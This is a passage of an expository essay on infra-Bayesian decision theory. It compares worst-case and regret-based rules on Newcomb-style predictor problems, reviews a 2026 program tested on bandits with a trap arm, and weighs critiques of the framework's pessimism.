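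One of the framework's developers replied to the commenter that infra-Bayesianism generalizes the rule of maximizing the lowest expected utility, while Halpern and Leung generalize the rule of minimizing the greatest expected regret. Halpern and Leung cite a closer relative of infra-Bayesianism, a rule by Chateauneuf and Faro that combines weighted distributions with lowest expected utility but has no method for updating the weights. The developer objected that regret works badly with learning. The nearest thing to a learning theory for regret is the theory of adversarial bandits, which becomes unworkable when actions affect later states. That theory also tacitly assumes that the adversary would have made the same moves if the learner had acted differently, which is false of Omega.

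Halpern and Leung's update is appropriate only if the same distribution generates all the observations, as when someone tosses one biased coin repeatedly. If the coin can change between tosses, early results don't help predict later ones. Murphy can change the distribution between rounds, so an infra-Bayesian agent can't rely on it staying the same within a hypothesis.

Minimizing the greatest regret also does badly on the predictor problems. In the table for XOR blackmail, the greatest regret is 0.00099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent pays. In counterfactual mugging, it is 0.5 for paying and about 0.495 for refusing, so the agent refuses. The contradiction outcome causes both mistakes, because the agent compares what it gets with what it would have got by contradicting the prediction.

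Kosoy noted in the exchange with Shah that one can still express regret as worst-case value if the hypotheses may depend on the agent's rewards. For each distribution, the modeller adds a constant to every act's expected reward, equal to 1 minus the best expected reward available under that distribution. An act's lowest score is then 1 minus its greatest regret. The formalism can therefore represent an agent that pays the blackmailer as easily as one that refuses. To that extent the critics are right that the answer depends on the encoding. The case for infra-Bayesianism therefore has to rest on particular ways of building hypotheses, such as Gelb's recipe for predictors.

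### What an updateless Bayesian lacks

An updateless Bayesian matches the infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. It does better with transparent boxes if the infra-Bayesian agent relies on hard-coded predictions. The Bayesian also needs an encoding, since somebody has to specify how outcomes depend on its policy.

When a reader asked what infra-Bayesianism adds to this, the answer was mainly about realizability, the problem that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it. Another commenter thought this argument, as usually stated, was "more naturally false than true". Some programs, called quines, print their own source code, so a system can contain a full description of itself. An agent could likewise store a compressed description of the rest of the world, with a gap where the description belongs. A small agent can't have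 a description ready for every possible world, because there are more large worlds than short descriptions, but it only needs to describe the likely ones.

This weakens the argument from size but not the argument from computing time, since an agent can't finish simulating a predictor that has to finish simulating the agent first. An updateless Bayesian can avoid the simulation by using a short rule such as "the box is full if I one-box", but so can an infra-Bayesian.

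The two agents can agree completely about Omega and still choose differently when another part of the problem, such as the size of the prize, is hard to predict. Suppose Omega puts between $500,000 and $1,000,000 in the box for a one-boxer and chooses the amount by a process the agent can't compute. The agent may also sell its place in the game for $600,000. An infra-Bayesian agent that allows any amount in the range sells, because the game guarantees only $500,000. A Bayesian who spreads probability evenly over the range values the game at $750,000 and plays.

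The objection therefore stands for the standard decision problems. Any reason to prefer sets of distributions must come from worlds that the agent can only partly describe, where a guarantee may be more useful than an average over made-up probabilities.

### Whether riches are the right test

The comparisons so far have favoured policies whose followers end up with more money. A causal decision theorist rejects this test, holding that one-boxers get more because they had better options, not because they chose better.

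*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a further argument for this view, based on what expected value is for. People usually calculate it because they don't know which option is best in light of all the facts. In Newcomb's problem they do know, because taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. So if they follow a calculation that favours one box, they choose an option they already know is not the best in light of the facts.

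Infra-Bayesianism has no independent answer to this, because it ranks complete policies by the reward that goes with them, and so defines a policy's value using the very test that the causal theorist rejects. Using sets of distributions doesn't favour either side. The agent takes both boxes unless the modeller links the contents to its policy.

The objection is weaker against somebody who designs an agent before Omega makes its prediction. Building a one-boxer at that point causes the box to be full, so even a causal decision theorist should build one. The disagreement is unchanged for a person already standing in front of the boxes.

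Anyone who does accept riches as the test must also apply it to the infra-Bayesian agent. In one of the textbook's exercises, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An evidential agent pays. It knows that it would take both boxes after seeing inside, so it expects about $1,000 if it refuses and about $900,000 if it pays and then takes one box.

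Suppose Omega is perfect and, if it is going to reveal the contents, fills the box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent that refuses to pay $100,000 to keep the contents hidden then faces the transparent problem, which the infra-Bayesian agent can't handle. With hard-coded predictions, every policy that refuses has a worst case of $1,000 or less, because Omega may have falsely predicted two-boxing and left the box empty. Paying and then one-boxing guarantees $900,000. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore pays, although it could have refused, one-boxed on the full box and left with $1,000,000.

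## A software agent tested in 2026, and the price of pessimism

The decisions described so far were calculated on paper. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first proof-of-concept program that learns and chooses by infra-Bayesian rules. They ran it on Newcomb's problem and several two-armed bandits. The Newcomb test shows little about predictors, but the bandit tests measure how much reward an agent loses by reasoning from the worst case.

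### How the program works

A credal set usually has infinitely many members, so a program can't list them all. Aryal and colleagues store only the extreme points, the members that aren't mixtures of other members. For a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7, these are the two ends of the interval. As with the mixtures of Omega's predictions, a mixture never scores below the worst of the members it combines, so some extreme point always has the lowest score in the set.

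The program can combine hypotheses in two ways. A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a weight and averages their values, as a Bayesian would. A Knightian mixture puts the hypotheses into one set without weights and takes the lowest value. Uncertainty is usually called Knightian when there are no grounds for assigning probabilities. The programmer can nest the two kinds of mixture, and most of the bandit results depend on where each is used.

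For an arm whose reward is 1 or 0, the order of past results doesn't matter, so the program stores only the number of pulls N and the total reward R. If the reward is 1 with probability p, a particular sequence of results has probability p<sup>R</sup>(1 − p)<sup>N−R</sup>. Suppose a classical mixture starts with equal weights on p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. A total reward of 7 in ten pulls is about 30 times as probable under p = 0.7, so the weight on that hypothesis rises to about 97%.

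In each round, the agent computes the lowest expected reward over the stored points for each policy in a finite grid. These policies may randomize. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest and draws an action from it. Then it updates by the rule that keeps a constant for reward on other branches. That rule is linear, so it creates no new extreme points and the list of stored points doesn't grow.

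As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single measure, which left nothing to minimize over. In four bandits with matched random seeds, its choices and regret were identical to those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

### The Newcomb test

Aryal and colleagues ran the program on their version of the game, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. They varied the predictor's accuracy α from 0.5 to 1. One-boxing earns 10α dollars on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so the best policy switches at α = 0.55. The program two-boxed below that point and one-boxed above it, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the optimum.

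This confirms that the program correctly maximizes a formula its programmers supplied. Its model of the world already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so its observations did not change its beliefs. Because those inputs determine a single payoff distribution for each policy, taking the minimum made no difference. A Bayesian program with the same formula and the same grid would have made the same choices.

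The agent's beliefs take its whole policy as a direct input, like the acausal belief functions that solve the transparent problem. The program therefore does not need hard-coded predictions, and it did not rely on the contradiction outcome or pseudocausality.

Aryal and colleagues did not test the contradiction outcome. Such a test would instead use hard-coded predictions. It could check whether the program ties with transparent boxes and a perfect Omega, and whether noise and repetition break the tie as Gelb's theorem predicts.

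They describe the agent as outperforming classical decision theory agents. With a perfect predictor, it earns $10 where a causal agent would earn $1, but they acknowledge that an evidential agent also takes one box. They report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game. Some of these games call for a randomized policy. The value learners that Bell and colleagues studied can have trouble settling on such a policy, but this program can pick one directly from its grid.

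### Two arms with unknown odds

In the first bandit test of worst-case reasoning, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly an adversary, picks new probabilities within these ranges every round, so past results don't help predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst-case probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2.

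Aryal and colleagues compare the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one corner of the allowed region. One of these Bayesian agents is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, the only one of the four corners where arm 1 is better. It always pulls arm 1 and, if the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, loses 0.5 per round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 per round, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

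So the infra-Bayesian agent has the lower worst-case regret, but the comparison is with a weak baseline. Agents certain of any of the other three corners also pull arm 2, and Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would too. The infra-Bayesian agent also isn't designed to keep regret low. Pulling arm 1 at random in 37.5% of rounds would cap the expected loss at about 0.19 per round, though it would also lower the guaranteed reward from 0.4 to about 0.36.

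The agent never switches, even if arm 1 gives higher rewards for thousands of rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent chose it. The agent also never switches because it has only one hypothesis. If an agent that planned ahead also gave some weight to a second hypothesis, that arm 1 always gives a reward with probability at least 0.6, it could try arm 1 for a while and go back if the results fell short. In the worst case, it would give up 0.1 of guaranteed reward in each trial round.

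Aryal and colleagues list as a limitation that their agent's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. This happens in this test because they measure regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. An agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret against the worst-case benchmark that Kosoy uses, which is 0.4 here.

### A trap behind the better arm

In the second test, the agent can learn something. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better arm is also a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000.

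The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but holds a Knightian mixture of "safe" and "risky". The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky, which Aryal and colleagues make either correct or badly wrong. A greedy agent picks the arm with the highest current value. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

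| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, prior 99% risky | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
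| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% risky | Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures fit a game of 100 rounds in which the trap goes off on 1% of pulls. The trapped arm's reward then averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull and the other arm's 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4.

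On this reading, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once in the median risky run, while the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. The Bayesian's catastrophe rate is about what we would expect from an agent that keeps pulling until the trap goes off, since a 1% risk taken 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It had learned which arm was better and avoided it because in a risky world the better arm is the trap. No choice earns more in a risky world than in a safe one, so the worst case the agent considers is always a risky world. It therefore behaves like a Bayesian who is certain the world is risky.

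Avoiding the better arm loses 0.4 per round in a safe world and saves 9.6 per round in a risky one, so this caution helps on average when the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is better makes the same calculation. It would avoid the trap with a 5% prior on a risky world, and with a 50% prior, a common choice for someone with no information, it would be as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The large gap in the table comes from giving the Bayesian a 1% prior when the true figure is 99%.

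The experiments include no Bayesian with a badly wrong prior in the mostly safe setting. A greedy agent that was 99% sure of danger would also keep to the worse arm there, and its regret would be close to 39.6. The experiments therefore show that the infra-Bayesian agent is protected against a prior that understates danger, but only by acting as if its prior overstated it. If we treat the median regret in each kind of world as typical and 1% of worlds are risky, the Bayesian's average regret is about 6.5 per game, including the rare disasters, and the infra-Bayesian agent's is about 39.

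### What the agent assumes the worst about

People have criticized worst-case reasoning as too pessimistic since the framework first appeared. A commenter on the 2020 introduction pointed out that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average case. In the worst case, a person dies of a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses policies by how well they do in that event.

Kosoy replied that the minimum applies only within each hypothesis. One hypothesis in the prior can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent would learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

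Another exchange under the same post shows that an agent's choice can depend on how the modeller represents uncertainty. A commenter imagined an agent playing a bandit while a meteor might crash through the ceiling. Playing on earns 0.6 normally and 0 if the meteor hits, while stopping to say goodbye to loved ones earns 0.55 normally and 0.1 if it hits. If "normal" and "meteor" are separate hypotheses with weights 0.95 and 0.05, playing on scores 0.57 and saying goodbye about 0.53, so the agent plays. If they are in one set without weights, the agent compares the worst cases, which are 0 for playing on and 0.1 for saying goodbye, so it stops to say goodbye. One of the framework's developers accepted this result but replied that an agent should normally have weighted hypotheses. A hypothesis under which every action does equally badly then has no effect on the choice.

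Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the second kind of belief about the trap. If they had given it separate weights on "safe" and "risky" instead, it would have acted like a Bayesian with the same prior and been equally vulnerable to a bad one.

Kosoy's reply is more convincing in a long game, because there the agent can find out whether the world is safe. It could pull the better arm until the trap first went off, then switch for good. In a risky world this takes 100 pulls on average and loses about 960, however long the game lasts. In a safe world it loses nothing, while always pulling the other arm loses 40,000 over 100,000 rounds. But the agent would have to plan across rounds to see that this test is worthwhile. The program chooses each pull for its immediate value, and Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work, some of it already under way.

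In a game of 100 rounds, the agent could gain at most 40 from the same test and would typically lose hundreds in a risky world. It could in principle learn the answer, but would risk losing too much to find out. If the trap ended the game instead of deducting 1,000, the test could be ruinous however long the game was. The reply therefore works when the agent can recover from its mistakes and has enough time to make up the loss.

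### Learning the adversary's limits

The program was given the limits on its adversary from the start, such as the ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The learner that Kosoy and Pathak published in October 2026 has to discover them. In their setting, the true hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the learner's choice to the average outcomes the adversary can produce.

The learner keeps an ellipsoidal region of choices and outcomes that the evidence so far supports, and picks the option whose worst outcome within the region is best. The region starts small and leaves out bad outcomes that the adversary hasn't yet produced, so the learner's estimates tend to be too high. While the average results stay inside the region, the learner earns roughly what it estimated, which is at least about as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. When they fall outside, it enlarges the region. This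 happens only a logarithmic number of times, so the total loss from these overestimates stays small. If the adversary never uses some of its options, the learner never detects them, but this doesn't reduce what it earns.

The first version of the algorithm plays each option for a fixed number of rounds before checking the results, and its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T<sup>2/3</sup>. The second checks after every round and moves on as soon as the results stray too far, so its regret grows only roughly as T<sup>1/2</sup>. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that gives a regret of 10,000 for the first version and 1,000 for the second. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement.

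This learner is pessimistic about what the adversary will do within its limits and optimistic about what those limits are. The trap agent assumes the worst about both. Optimism can also lead to losses, since the Bayesian that lost 609.6 in the median run was in effect optimistic about the trap. The regret bound of Kosoy and Pathak also grows with the range between the best and worst possible rewards, which is about 1,000 in the trap game, so a bound of this kind guarantees little in a game of 100 rounds with a rare disaster.

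### Worlds that are already worse than chance

A later critic accepted pessimism for most situations, arguing that most things people care about are already in good order and that a random change to a human body or a city nearly always makes it worse. So an agent that doesn't know what a change will do is right to expect harm.

The critic then described cases where this reason fails. Random guessing on a five-option multiple-choice test scores 20% on average, so scrambling a set of answers that scores below 20% would raise its expected score. A minefield left over from a war is worse than a wasteland, so random meteorite strikes would improve it by setting off some of the mines. In a world that a hostile power had arranged to cause as much suffering as possible, sabotage would probably help. According to the critic, infra-Bayesianism leads to exactly the wrong choices in such cases, because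 an agent using it expects every unknown change to make things worse.

In the test example, suppose the agent knows that its present answers score 5%. If it can replace them by rolling a fair die, rolling again on a six, it does so, because the expected score rises to 20%. If it can only hand the answers to a scrambling process it knows nothing about, the worst case is 0%, so it keeps the 5%. The agent is therefore willing to use randomness it understands but refuses a process for which it has no probabilities. That refusal is a mistake if unknown processes usually behave like random ones, as the critic believes. An agent could learn this from experience if this were among its hypotheses, but not from a single encounter with a minefield.

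The critic's remedy, called "Meso-Bayesianism", is to have Murphy push outcomes towards the level that pure randomness would produce. The agent would then value the unknown scrambling process at 20% and use it. But if the process belongs to someone who wants the agent to fail, the score could still be 0%, so the remedy gives up the guarantee that is Kosoy's main reason for using the worst case.

A related objection concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory that gives the agent no special place in the world. The objection rests on the moral assumption that the badness of identical copies of an experience grows more slowly than their number. An agent that assumes the worst about everything it can't observe will suppose that hidden places, such as the insides of quarks, already contain vast numbers of copies of every possible torment. If badness grew with the natural logarithm of one plus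 the number of copies, the first copy of a torture would add about 0.69. If a billion copies already existed, one more would add about a billionth. For good experiences, the agent assumes that no hidden copies exist, so each new one counts in full. It would therefore create a person and torture them for a hundred years if that got a child an ice cream.

One reader replied to this argument that an agent soon learns the world isn't as bad as possible. The agent can see that the chair in the room is intact, so some law must be keeping it intact, and the agent has no reason to break the chair. This reply works for chairs, but the argument is about places the agent can never inspect. Kosoy's principle of assuming the worst only about the unknowable doesn't help, because the objection relies on that principle. The critic who raised the objection reports that Kosoy considers the problem serious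 but has sometimes been inclined to accept the conclusion, reasoning that an agent that creates suffering gives up the chance to create happiness instead.

The objection fails if the badness of copies adds up, though the physicalist theory assumes a strong form of the opposite. The objection also doesn't affect the predictor problems, where the reward depends only on what the agent does and observes, so hidden copies of an outcome don't change it.
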